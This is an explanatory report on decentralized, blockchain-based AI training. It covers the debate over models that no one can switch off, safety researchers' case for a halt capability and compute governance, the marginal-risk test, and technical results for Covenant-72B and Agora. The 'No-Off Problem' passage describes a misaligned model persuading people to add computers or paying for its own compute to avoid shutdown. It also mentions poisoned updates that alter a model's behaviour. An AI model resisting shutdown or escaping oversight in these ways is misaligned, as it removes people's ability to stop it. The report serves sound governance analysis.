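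This benefit does not depend on removing the off switch. As Long explains, federated learning normally uses a central server to combine the changes, and whoever runs the server can stop the training. Newer versions let participants exchange changes directly, but they typically assume that everyone is trustworthy, which an open network cannot assume. In the best-documented public run, Agora trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, so using private data was not the purpose.

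### Would something less drastic work?

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps of the argument, even if they are right. Those steps are objections to letting one company or government control the switch alone, and several arrangements could prevent that while leaving some way to stop a dangerous model.

Competition is the simplest protection against a shutdown, because when there are many suppliers, none can cut everyone off. When Fable 5 disappeared, customers still had Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Proponents of AI that no one can switch off can reply that one government has power over both companies, as the request to OpenAI showed. That government had no such direct power over Kimi K2.7. Competition therefore offers real protection if several countries can produce good models, but Long answers that few will be able to afford it.

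His own proposal is that smaller countries pool their computing power in a shared model, in return for part ownership and a say in its design. But governments could do this through an ordinary treaty that also set out how to halt the model. Proponents would find ownership by a single government less reassuring, because it would break up a private monopoly by giving the state the power to switch the model off.

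Open weights go further, because no one can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Governments could still limit their use to some extent. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users still takes specialized hardware, most of it in big data centers that a government can find. That might be an acceptable compromise for people who fear both concentrated power and uncontrollable AI.

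Long argued in 2024 that no company could keep spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on models and then giving them away. He also explained that companies do this because a developer that has fallen behind can win users by releasing its weights. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the very best models will stay open, but a weaker reason to expect open models to disappear, because some developer will always be behind.

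The Pluralis alternative is less open than open weights in one respect. Long wants to stop anyone from extracting a complete copy of the model, because a rival could otherwise run it more cheaply and leave the contributors with nothing. Users would depend on the network for access. The owners would decide together how the model may change, under agreed standards of safety and responsible use. That is hard to reconcile with the "uncensored" competitor Long had promised five months earlier. A user who feared censorship by a company would have to trust a community of owners instead.

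A network can also separate the power to stop a model from the power to change it. A company that runs a model on its own servers has both powers, which is why the second step of the argument sounds natural. But a network's rules could let a large majority of owners halt a model without letting them edit it or choose who uses it. Proponents might object that a government could pressure the majority, or that a few rich holders could buy a majority. The second worry is serious for Bittensor because its stake is so concentrated, but it applies equally to every other decision that stake controls.

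Legal limits are the remaining option. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism. Proponents see this as one more promise. The executive order of June 2 is a poor test of such promises, because a president can set aside a policy he alone adopted. A law that courts enforce is harder to ignore. Still, Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely acted under a law Congress passed in 2018, so a law with vague limits may not protect anyone.

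### The "No-Off Problem"

Some proponents accept that removing the off switch creates its own danger. Long named this danger the "No-Off Problem" and called it the most significant long-term risk of the kind of network he was proposing. Kryś and colleagues cite his paper as evidence that the decentralized-AI community has recognized the problem, but add that nobody has a clear solution.

Long explains why stopping such a model would be hard. A company can shut down its servers on the orders of a few people, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough computers remain to hold all of its parts. To stop it, participants would have to leave at about the same time, and each would lose income by leaving. The more valuable the model became, the more they would lose, and the more newcomers would want to take their places. A model that was good at influencing people could persuade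 them to add more computers.

Long nevertheless argues that decentralized networks would reduce the total risk from advanced AI. Companies would have less reason to race one another if cooperation produced better models. Nobody could strip out a model's safeguards in private, because nobody would have a complete copy. The training data and methods would be public, so users would know what had gone into the model. He claims that this openness would eliminate the risk of hidden dangerous behavior, whether planted or accidental.

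That last claim is too strong. A published recipe does not reveal everything a model will do, and Long's own paper warns that contributors to an open network could send false updates to alter a model's behavior. His argument about racing relies on networks outgrowing the largest companies, which none had done. He also does not estimate how the reduced risks compare with the added one, so his conclusion that the total would fall is a judgment, made by someone whose company is building such a network.

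Long does suggest a way to stop training in an emergency. If a network checks only a sample of its participants' work and fines those it catches cheating, outsiders willing to lose enough money could join repeatedly and ruin the model with bad updates. But this would not stop people from using a finished model, and it would no longer work if the network learned to check all work almost perfectly and with little computation, which its builders are trying to achieve. Long writes that the only remaining option might then be physical, such as disrupting the communication lines that connect the computers.

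## The safety objection, and the view that the networks matter little

Long accepts the loss of an off switch in order to spread control over AI more widely. Some AI safety researchers think wider control is not nearly worth that loss, because they expect the world to need a way to stop AI, possibly soon. Other researchers doubt that blockchain networks will make much difference either way.

### Why some researchers want an off switch

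The fullest case for an off switch comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) expect AI to surpass human experts at all intellectual work, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s. They argue that nobody knows how to give such systems goals compatible with human survival. They think that if companies build these systems soon anyway, humanity will by default lose control and probably die out.

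Barnett and Scher define a *halt* as a worldwide moratorium on developing and using the most advanced AI, which could last for decades. An *off switch* is the ability to impose a halt, including the monitoring, laws and institutions that governments would need. Barnett and Scher want a halt eventually but acknowledge that it has too little political support, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt".

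The switch that Barnett and Scher have in mind doesn't exist yet. Even the order that took Fable 5 offline affected only one company. So blockchain networks can't remove this safeguard, but they could make it much harder to build.

People who don't expect AI to escape human control might still want an off switch as insurance against other dangers. Barnett and Scher also worry about war between great powers, a permanent global dictatorship, and terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds mass unemployment to the problems a halt could address.

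An off switch gives great power to whoever holds it. Barnett and Scher admit that central control of computing power creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. They compare four possible futures and rate even the one they prefer, an off switch followed by a halt, as a medium risk for authoritarian rule. They propose that many countries hold the switch together under a treaty that binds them all equally. Like the network builders, they fear concentrated power, but they would divide control of the switch instead of eliminating that control.

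Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments must act before the danger is obvious. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a copy can run on just a few, so it is much easier to stop training than to stop use. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove to other countries that every copy is gone. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves copies on many machines. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

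He adds that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show how much restriction is enough, because the same uncertainty could justify almost any limit on AI.

### How peer-to-peer networks could weaken it

Plans for an off switch rely on controlling computer chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives three reasons why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings that use a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. The number of arithmetic operations used in training is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to this approach.

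Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about *peer-to-peer* networks, in which computers coordinate directly with one another instead of through a central server. Such a network can reorganize itself when a machine fails, and the same ability would help protect it from a government.

A government can at least approach the owners of data centers where people run ordinary open-weight models on a large scale. A true peer-to-peer network might train or run a model with what Kryś and colleagues call "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Officials might not know a training run was happening, because its computers would be scattered among many owners. The same training methods could also make it easier for developers to split up a run to avoid government reporting thresholds, though Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

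They also worry that the networks would let more people build and own powerful models. This would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stopped, because the networks would give people another way to get unrestricted models.

Some builders also say that a successful network would weaken government control of AI, but they welcome this. Toth and Oprisa write that governments can use computing power to control AI because so few suppliers provide it, and that decentralized training "attacks this bottleneck directly".

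Barnett points out, however, that leading AI companies also publish research on efficient training across distant sites. These methods would probably keep improving even if every blockchain network closed. The networks add a way to pay strangers to take part and an attempt to do without a coordinator.

### What the switch would have to stop

How much an off switch would help depends on what has gone wrong. The simplest case is misuse, in which someone uses a model to commit fraud, break into computers or develop a weapon. A company that runs its own model can watch for this and close the person's account. On a network of independent machines, if one owner refuses a request, another might accept it. Shutting down the whole model would also cut off everyone with an honest purpose. Refusing particular requests would be more useful, but a censorship-resistant network is meant to prevent that.

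A *misaligned* model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is a different problem from misuse. Long considers misuse possible with existing models but associates misalignment mainly with more capable ones that can act on their own. Closing accounts would not help, because the danger would come from the model itself. Someone would have to quickly stop every running copy. The lack of an off switch matters most in this case, especially if the model could earn money to pay for its own computers.

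A model can also be unsafe because nobody is responsible for testing or correcting it. Suppose that a network's model regularly gives the wrong dose for a common medicine. It will keep harming people until someone notices the fault and has the authority to fix it, even if nobody is misusing the model and it has no goals of its own. An off switch would help only if someone was monitoring the model closely enough to know when to use it.

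The networks have not yet produced a clear example of such an orphaned model. Strangers trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, but a named organization, Covenant AI, ran the project and published the model. Users therefore know where to report faults, though Covenant AI can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why the networks may matter little for now

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study government control of computing power, think fears about this kind of training are overstated. They argue that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a leading model, even if they spread the work over many sites, so governments can watch those companies and track the chips they buy. Companies that rent out computing power already collect data on how much each customer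 uses, and could share it to catch anyone who splits a large job among several of them.

Building the capacity in secret would also be difficult. Even if it were split among many smaller sites, each would be too big to hide, and laying the large amounts of fiber-optic cable needed to connect them would be visible. If future models need even more computing power, there will still be few possible owners.

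Heim and Pilz were mainly discussing distributed training, in which one company uses several data centers. Their argument applies only partly to blockchain networks. They counted individual owners, while a blockchain network is meant to combine the chips of many small owners. But a network that attracts no big owners can use only the chips that everyone else has. It also has to connect them over the internet, which Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI told Transformer is too slow and unreliable for training leading models. He considered such training almost impossible on a network of ordinary computers.

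The results so far support the view that these networks matter little. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands. It performed about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Clark judged this "a long way from the frontier" but thought the technology was important to track.

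The Transformer article adds a caveat about *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. The chips need to exchange updates less often than in ordinary training, so the work is easier to spread out. Kryś and colleagues explain that a model may generate text a thousand times for each time it learns from the results. A contributor can generate text and return only that text and its scores. Kryś and colleagues also say that a single Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters.

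If reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of building a model, companies may have less need for the huge sites and cables that make them easy to watch. Erdil stressed that this was very uncertain. The networks would still need a good model to start from, because reinforcement learning improves an existing model.

The two sides disagree more fundamentally about what to compare the networks with. Doubters compare them with the best models at any given time, which the networks may never catch up with. The safety objection depends on whether the networks can reach a fixed level of danger, however far ahead the leading companies are by then. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a network has a thousandth of the computing power that a dangerous model would need today. Even if the network never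 grew, it could train such a model after a little over six years at the slower rate, or less than two at the faster one.

That calculation assumes the improvements reach the network, but companies increasingly keep theirs secret. Being behind might also make the networks safer, because the rest of the world would have time to prepare. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if the networks stay well behind and people can develop good enough defenses. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

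### The claim that the networks are centralized in practice

Some critics dismiss the networks because, they say, a few insiders already control them. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's shared governance a sham. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people jointly held the keys needed to approve upgrades. Dare claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the group and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets and timing large token sales to pressure the company.

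Steeves did not address these accusations in the posts that The Block quoted. Dare was in a bitter dispute, so his account of Steeves's motives and private influence needs support from other evidence. The three-person group matters more, because a network that three people can change is under someone's control. Other evidence also suggests that a few parties can control these networks. Lui and Sun found that a few wallets held most of the stake in the typical Bittensor subnet, and the Agora run could not continue without Pluralis's own machines.

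If the critics are right, supporters have not yet built the system they promise, and safety researchers are objecting to something that does not yet exist. But a network's founders may later give up their powers, as many say they intend to. A large network with a few people in charge could be dangerous, but someone would still be able to stop it. Small size offers a different kind of reassurance, because a small network with no off switch could grow until it became dangerous.

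### The marginal-risk test

Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized AI by its *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this test for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask how much such a model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that writes scam emails adds little risk if scammers can easily write equally convincing ones themselves.

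*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the test:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess how serious it would be without open models.
3. Assess the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that releasing the weights adds to the risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The baseline for judging the danger of blockchain networks has to include the open-weight models that well-funded companies have already released. Kapoor and colleagues explain that a developer can't see what people do with published weights, and that users can train away the safeguards. Anyone who wants a model that its maker can't switch off can already download one. Covenant-72B is only about as good as a model that Meta gave away in 2023, so it offers a criminal almost nothing new. Compared with that baseline,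 the models the networks have trained so far add very little danger.

The answer could change if companies stopped releasing good models, as Long predicts. Networks like the one he is building would then become more useful and more dangerous, since people would have fewer alternatives.

Networks could also add danger without training anything, by running models that companies have already released. The added danger comes from uses that require a lot of computing power, since someone who needs only one copy of a model can run it on a few GPUs without a network. Barnett's main example is AI that can do AI research, which could speed up progress just by running on many chips. Doing that today usually requires a data center, whose owner can refuse, but a large peer-to-peer network might have no owner who could refuse.

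Some designs could reduce the risk instead. Pluralis intends to make models that nobody can copy in full, which might make them harder to misuse than models with open weights, but might also make them harder to stop.

The test has limits. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, past studies had not clearly measured the added risk. A lack of evidence does not show that the risk is low, and they were writing in early 2024, about much weaker models. Their test also covers only deliberate misuse, so it would need changes to assess misaligned models or models that nobody maintains. And because each comparison includes earlier releases in its baseline, many small additions could together create a large danger that no single test would detect. This matters more if Barnett is right that releasing a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse.

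### Four questions of fact

Supporters, safety critics and doubters have different values, but they also disagree about four questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **How capable are the networks?** Supporters need models that people would choose over commercial ones. Safety critics worry about models that are capable enough to be dangerous, even if better ones exist. Doubters expect the networks to fall short of both.
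2. **Who can stop a network from the inside?** If its founders or a few large token holders can, it has an off switch, whatever its builders promise. Supporters would then have to trust those people not to use it, and safety critics would have to trust them to use it when necessary.
3. **What can outsiders reach?** Even if nobody inside a network can stop it, governments and companies may control things it depends on, such as chips and internet services. The more they control, the weaker both the promise and the threat of AI that no one can switch off.
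4. **What happens to a model when its network stops?** If people have complete copies, shutting down the network does not shut down the model. If the model exists only in pieces on the network's computers, it may disappear when they disconnect, and its users will lose the access that supporters wanted to guarantee.

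## How a model is trained over ordinary internet connections

How capable the networks can become depends partly on whether scattered machines can train one large model together. Processors in a data center exchange data over links more than a thousand times faster than a typical home connection. Engineers have found several ways to train with much less traffic, but most make the model somewhat worse or use more computing power.

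### Why training normally needs fast links

The simplest way to share the work is *data parallelism*. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. At each step, each machine calculates how every parameter should change. The machines then average their results and apply the same change to every copy. Each exchange contains one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model.

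Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen if people trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections, which typically upload 60 megabits per second:

1. The model has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits each, sending and receiving one full set takes about 8 days.
2. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion word fragments (which AI researchers call tokens), about 63 million at a time. That makes roughly 235,000 updates.
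3. At 8 days per update, training would take about 5,000 years.

The calculation understates the difficulty in one way, because it assumes that every participant could hold the whole model, which is far too big for a home computer. But it also assumes a method that nobody would use. By the same arithmetic, machines could finish an exchange within ten minutes if the model had at most about 600 million parameters.

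Besides slow connections, training has to cope with machines that fail or leave. In ordinary training, no machine can begin the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so a single failure stops them all. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Meta owned those machines and could restart them, but in a network of strangers, people may leave at any moment and not come back.

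### Exchanging updates less often

One remedy is to let each machine train alone for longer. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out the version that most later projects build on. They work at Google DeepMind, which was interested in connecting separate clusters of processors. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Every machine starts from the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy on its own share of the data, for example for 500 steps, without contacting the others.
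3. Each machine works out how far its copy has moved from the starting point. This is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The machines average their pseudo-gradients and use the result to update the shared model. The update also includes some *momentum*, which means that it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier updates.

In the main test, eight machines trained a model of 150 million parameters for 64,000 steps and exchanged updates only 128 times. The model scored 15.02 on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A conventional run with the same amount of data and computing scored a slightly worse 15.30. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the machines exchanged updates every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

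Later tests were less favorable. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 512 million parameters and exchanged updates every 50 steps. Conventional training reached a loss of 2.69. DiLoCo did worse as more machines joined, with a loss of 2.81 on eight machines, 2.87 on 16 and 2.93 on 32.

Spreading training across more machines makes the model worse for the same amount of computing, which is a serious weakness for a network that hopes to attract thousands of people. Epoch AI estimates that going from one machine to eight affects quality as much as cutting computing power by a third. If the trend continued, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computing as a conventional run to produce an equally good model. This is a large extrapolation, but it suggests that adding participants brings diminishing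 returns.

### Sending only the largest changes

The machines can also send less in each exchange. Sarfi and colleagues developed SparseLoCo, a method that sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later. Several of its authors work at Covenant AI, which used the method to train Covenant-72B.

In each round, every machine trains alone, as in DiLoCo, and then follows these rules:

- **Total** = this round's change + 0.95 × the remainder saved from earlier rounds
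- **Message** = the largest entries in the total, heavily rounded
- **New remainder** = total − message

The machines average all the messages and apply the result to the shared model.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and each machine can send one change per round. In the first round, a machine's training changes the first parameter by 0.9 and the second by 0.5. The machine sends the 0.9 and saves the 0.5. In the second round, training changes the parameters by 0.6 and 0.4. The machine multiplies the saved 0.5 by 0.95 and adds it to the 0.4, for a total of 0.875. This is more than 0.6, so the machine sends the 0.875 and saves the 0.6. Small changes to a parameter are therefore sent eventually if they keep going in the same direction.

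The rounding is severe. SparseLoCo stores each value in two bits, which allows only four possible levels, but Sarfi and colleagues found that this barely affected the result. They compared the methods on the 512-million-parameter model, using eight machines. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged updates every 15 steps:

| Method | Size of each update | Number of exchanges | Final loss (lower is better) |
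|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of changes | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of changes | 5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |

With the better SparseLoCo setting, each machine sent less than 3 gigabytes over the whole run, compared with about 2,500 gigabytes for conventional training, and the model was almost as good. SparseLoCo also beat DiLoCo, which is surprising given how much it discards. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the saved remainder does the same job as DiLoCo's momentum. Without momentum, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87.

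SparseLoCo only partly solves the problem of adding machines. With 32 machines and 50 steps between exchanges, its best loss was 2.88, well above 2.69. The gap was smaller in a test with 2 billion parameters and 16 machines, where SparseLoCo reached 2.36 and conventional training reached 2.34.

### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo both require every participant to hold the entire model. That excludes most people from training a large one, however good their internet connection is. *Pipeline parallelism*, the alternative used in Bittensor's IOTA, gives each machine only a few of the model's layers.

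The machines then have to send signals forward and corrections back, and these are also large. In Pluralis's Agora run, the uncompressed signal for one passage of 4,096 word fragments would have been 671 megabits. Sending it from one machine to the next over a connection of 200 megabits per second would take more than three seconds in each direction.

Pluralis shrinks the signal by changing the model's design. Each word fragment normally carries 5,120 numbers as it moves between layers. Pluralis restricts what the layers can add to those numbers, so that about 51 are enough to reconstruct all 5,120 exactly, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 100. The restriction also makes the model less flexible. The Agora model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

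IOTA also compresses the data that computers send each other during training. Quinque and colleagues found that inserting narrow layers made training much slower, because it blocked the shortcuts that let information skip past layers. Their design therefore leaves part of each shortcut open. It reduces 2,048 numbers to 32 and halves their precision, which makes the data 128 times smaller. A model of 1.5 billion parameters learned nearly as quickly with this compression as without it. But the test used at most 400 million word fragments, and Quinque and colleagues wanted to check the method on up to 100 billion.

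Splitting a model also makes it more disruptive when a machine leaves, because a passage partway through the pipeline can lose a machine it needs. In an earlier design called SWARM, if a machine left while corrections were on their way back, the system had to start that passage again. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead finds a spare machine to connect the machines on either side of the gap. In the paper's tests, this and better routing cut training time by up to 45%.

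Pipelines suit large models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent between machines but roughly quadruples the computation inside each one, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

The two approaches can also work together. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each stage of a split model. A group of people with modest machines could then do the job of one participant with a large server.

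### Generating answers in many places

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines because each can generate answers separately. The largest example Epoch AI found was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes generated answers to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

The model attempted each problem several times. If every attempt got the same score, there was nothing to learn from, so INTELLECT-2 discarded them all. This meant generating more answers, and the machines generating answers used four times as much computing as the ones updating the model.

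Contributors used *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, in which they keep working with an older copy of the model, often two to five updates behind, while the new one downloads. The training machines then have to run each answer through the current model, which takes extra computing. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much quality the model loses by learning from an outdated copy's answers. Prime Intellect ran its next and larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

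### Covenant-72B: a large model on Bittensor

Covenant-72B is the most ambitious test of SparseLoCo. Participants on Bittensor's Subnet 3 trained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion word fragments. Lidin and colleagues describe how each round worked:

1. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes.
2. It compressed its changes and uploaded them to an online storage account with the company Cloudflare.
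3. A validator scored the uploads with Gauntlet and chose which ones would count.
4. Every participant downloaded the chosen updates, averaged them and applied the result, so that all the copies matched again.

SparseLoCo reduced the data participants had to send by compressing each update and exchanging updates less often. It divided most of the model into blocks of 4,096 parameters and sent only the 64 largest changes from each. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would have taken 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. Participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, so the total saving was more than 4,000-fold compared with sending uncompressed updates at every step.

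Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the processors were training 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, which used a method based on DiLoCo to train a model one-seventh the size, the figure was about 82%. Its participants trained for 38 minutes and then spent more than 8 minutes exchanging updates.

Lidin and colleagues give this timing for connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but those speeds look too slow for it. Even after compression, one update to a model of this size is about 2 gigabytes, and a participant might need to download 19 of them. At 500 megabits per second, that would take about ten minutes. The numbers fit much better if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, which would mean a participant needed about 4 gigabits per second, much more than most homes have.

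#### Who took part

Anyone was allowed to join the run, but few people could have supplied the hardware. Each participant had to hold and train a complete copy of the model, and Lidin and colleagues expected each to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are data center chips. Some participants contributed more.

Each round could accept updates from no more than 20 participants. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates per round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. At least 70 took part at some point in the run. The true number may be higher, because Lidin and colleagues counted places on the subnet, and a place can pass from one owner to another.

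Covenant-72B showed that about 20 owners of powerful servers, in different places and without prior approval, could train a model together. Lidin and colleagues write that they trained the model over "commodity internet", where "commodity" describes the connections, not the computers. These facts don't support the claim that large-scale training no longer needs data centers, as headlines such as *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) suggest.

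The participants also relied on Cloudflare's storage to exchange all their updates, so they didn't have to connect to one another directly and the validator could easily inspect the files. They relied on the validator to choose which updates the model learned from.

#### What the method cost in quality

Nobody knows how much better Covenant-72B would have been with conventional training. Sarfi and colleagues say it would be too expensive to repeat a run of this size in a data center with the same data. Their small experiments give some reason to expect that conventional training would have produced a better model. The machines training Covenant-72B sent 1.56% of their changes to the model. In tests with eight machines and 50 steps between exchanges, that setting produced a loss of 2.89 (lower is better), compared with 2.78 for the best SparseLoCo setting and 2.69 for conventional training.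 The machines training Covenant-72B exchanged updates more often than that, so the gap may have been smaller.

Fewer people took part than planned, so the organizers extended the training schedule. Later, when the model stopped improving, they made each update to the shared model about a third smaller, which helped.

### Agora: a smaller model on smaller machines

By contrast, Pluralis's Agora run, from May 14 to June 23, 2026, required only one GPU per contributor. The model was much smaller, however, and learned from 500 billion word fragments.

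Pluralis divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. It ran the first and last stages, with six layers each, only on its own machines. Each of the five middle stages had four layers and ran on four Pluralis machines plus any that contributors added. Programs called *trainers*, which needed no GPU, sent each passage of text through the stages, giving more work to faster machines and skipping any that had stopped responding. Each trainer could handle only one passage at a time, so about 745 ran at once.

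The machines within a stage held copies of the same layers, and these copies had to stay similar. Agora averaged their parameters instead of their gradients because parameters change slowly and can arrive a little late, while gradients change sharply from one step to the next and are useful only if they arrive immediately. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged 5% of their parameters in the background while training continued, so covering all of them took 400 steps.

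A new machine's copy of the model was usually out of date by the time it had downloaded, and could have set the others back. The machine therefore spent 400 steps receiving averages without affecting them, then another 100 training on real text. At about 50 seconds per step, this took roughly seven hours. Any machine that failed two out of three averaging rounds removed itself from the run.

#### Contributors and their hardware

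Each contributor needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a short enough network delay. Pluralis barred most data center GPUs to show that the system could work without them. Of the 330 nodes, 55% used gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and 5090), 23% used professional workstation cards, and 22% used the L40S, a data center card that Pluralis allowed.

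Many of these machines were probably servers, so the term "consumer GPUs" may still be misleading. Half of them had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming computer has. By late June, the L40S had become the most common card in the run.

The 330 nodes belonged to 176 operators, and only about 60 could take part at once. Pluralis kept this limit even though many more people wanted to join. Of the 612 internet addresses that requested a place, 208 got in, typically after several hours of trying. Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages supplied 30% of the run's computing power, and it had 20 more machines in the middle stages, so its total share was higher.

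#### Results

The run processed about 170,000 word fragments per second. Per unit of computing power, that was 63% of the speed of a comparable model on data center GPUs. Network delay was a bigger problem than bandwidth. Contributors with the longest delays completed about 40% less work than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower cards. Bandwidth above the 200-megabit minimum made no difference.

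About two-thirds of the way through training, many contributors left at about the same time. The model's loss rose briefly, then recovered without anyone stepping in. In experiments on a smaller model, though, learning slowed badly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging.

The model finished with a training loss of 2.41. Pluralis also trained a reference model on a conventional cluster for a little under half as many steps, and the reference model's loss was slightly lower over that period. Both models used the same compressed signals and partial averaging, so the small gap shows only the effect of unreliable, mismatched machines. It doesn't show how much compression reduced the model's quality.

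### Larger runs since

Sarfi and colleagues described Covenant-72B in a July 2026 revision of their paper as the largest model that independent participants had trained together over the internet. Neither Agora nor any later run of this kind seems to have produced a larger one.

A much larger open project began in September. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters at a time, with 18 trillion word fragments of training data. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it works, so anyone can follow the run. But the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated the computing power, rather than strangers pooling their machines.

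In October 2026, Vance-Law and Bligen surveyed nearly 30 alternatives to concentrated AI for the Decentralization Research Center. They found working systems at almost every level of the industry. The two exceptions were chip manufacturing and training on the scale of the leading models.

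## How capable the networks are and whether they could reach the frontier

The models these networks have trained from scratch are years behind the leading ones. The models they run for users are much better, but outside companies made them.

### Test results for the trained models

Developers often compare language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as law, medicine and physics. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B alongside two other models trained over the internet and three trained in data centers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, on HellaSwag and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

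| Model | Where it was trained | Word fragments | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open entry | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet, whitelisted | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience (40B) | Internet, whitelisted | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| K2 (65B) | Data center | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
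| Llama 2 70B | Data center | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Data center | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |

Covenant-72B did far better than the other two internet-trained models. INTELLECT-1 scored below the smallest Llama 2 model, and Consilience, which Nous Research trained on Psyche, scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues tested a copy of Consilience from its first training run and describe its training as ongoing, so the score may understate what a finished model could do.

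Covenant-72B also roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored higher on MMLU and one other test but lower on the other five that Lidin and colleagues used.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B trained mainly on DCLM, a collection of filtered web text published in 2024, after Llama 2 came out. In its last phase, it trained on a curated mixture that was about 27% instruction-following examples and 13% mathematics. Lidin and colleagues suspect that differences in data and training recipes, not the internet connections, explain why Covenant-72B fell short on some tests. The same differences could also explain why it did well on others.

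Covenant AI also trained a chat version, with uneven results. It scored 26.3% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, compared with 10.7% for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 19.1% for K2's. On MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, it scored 39.7%, slightly below even the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

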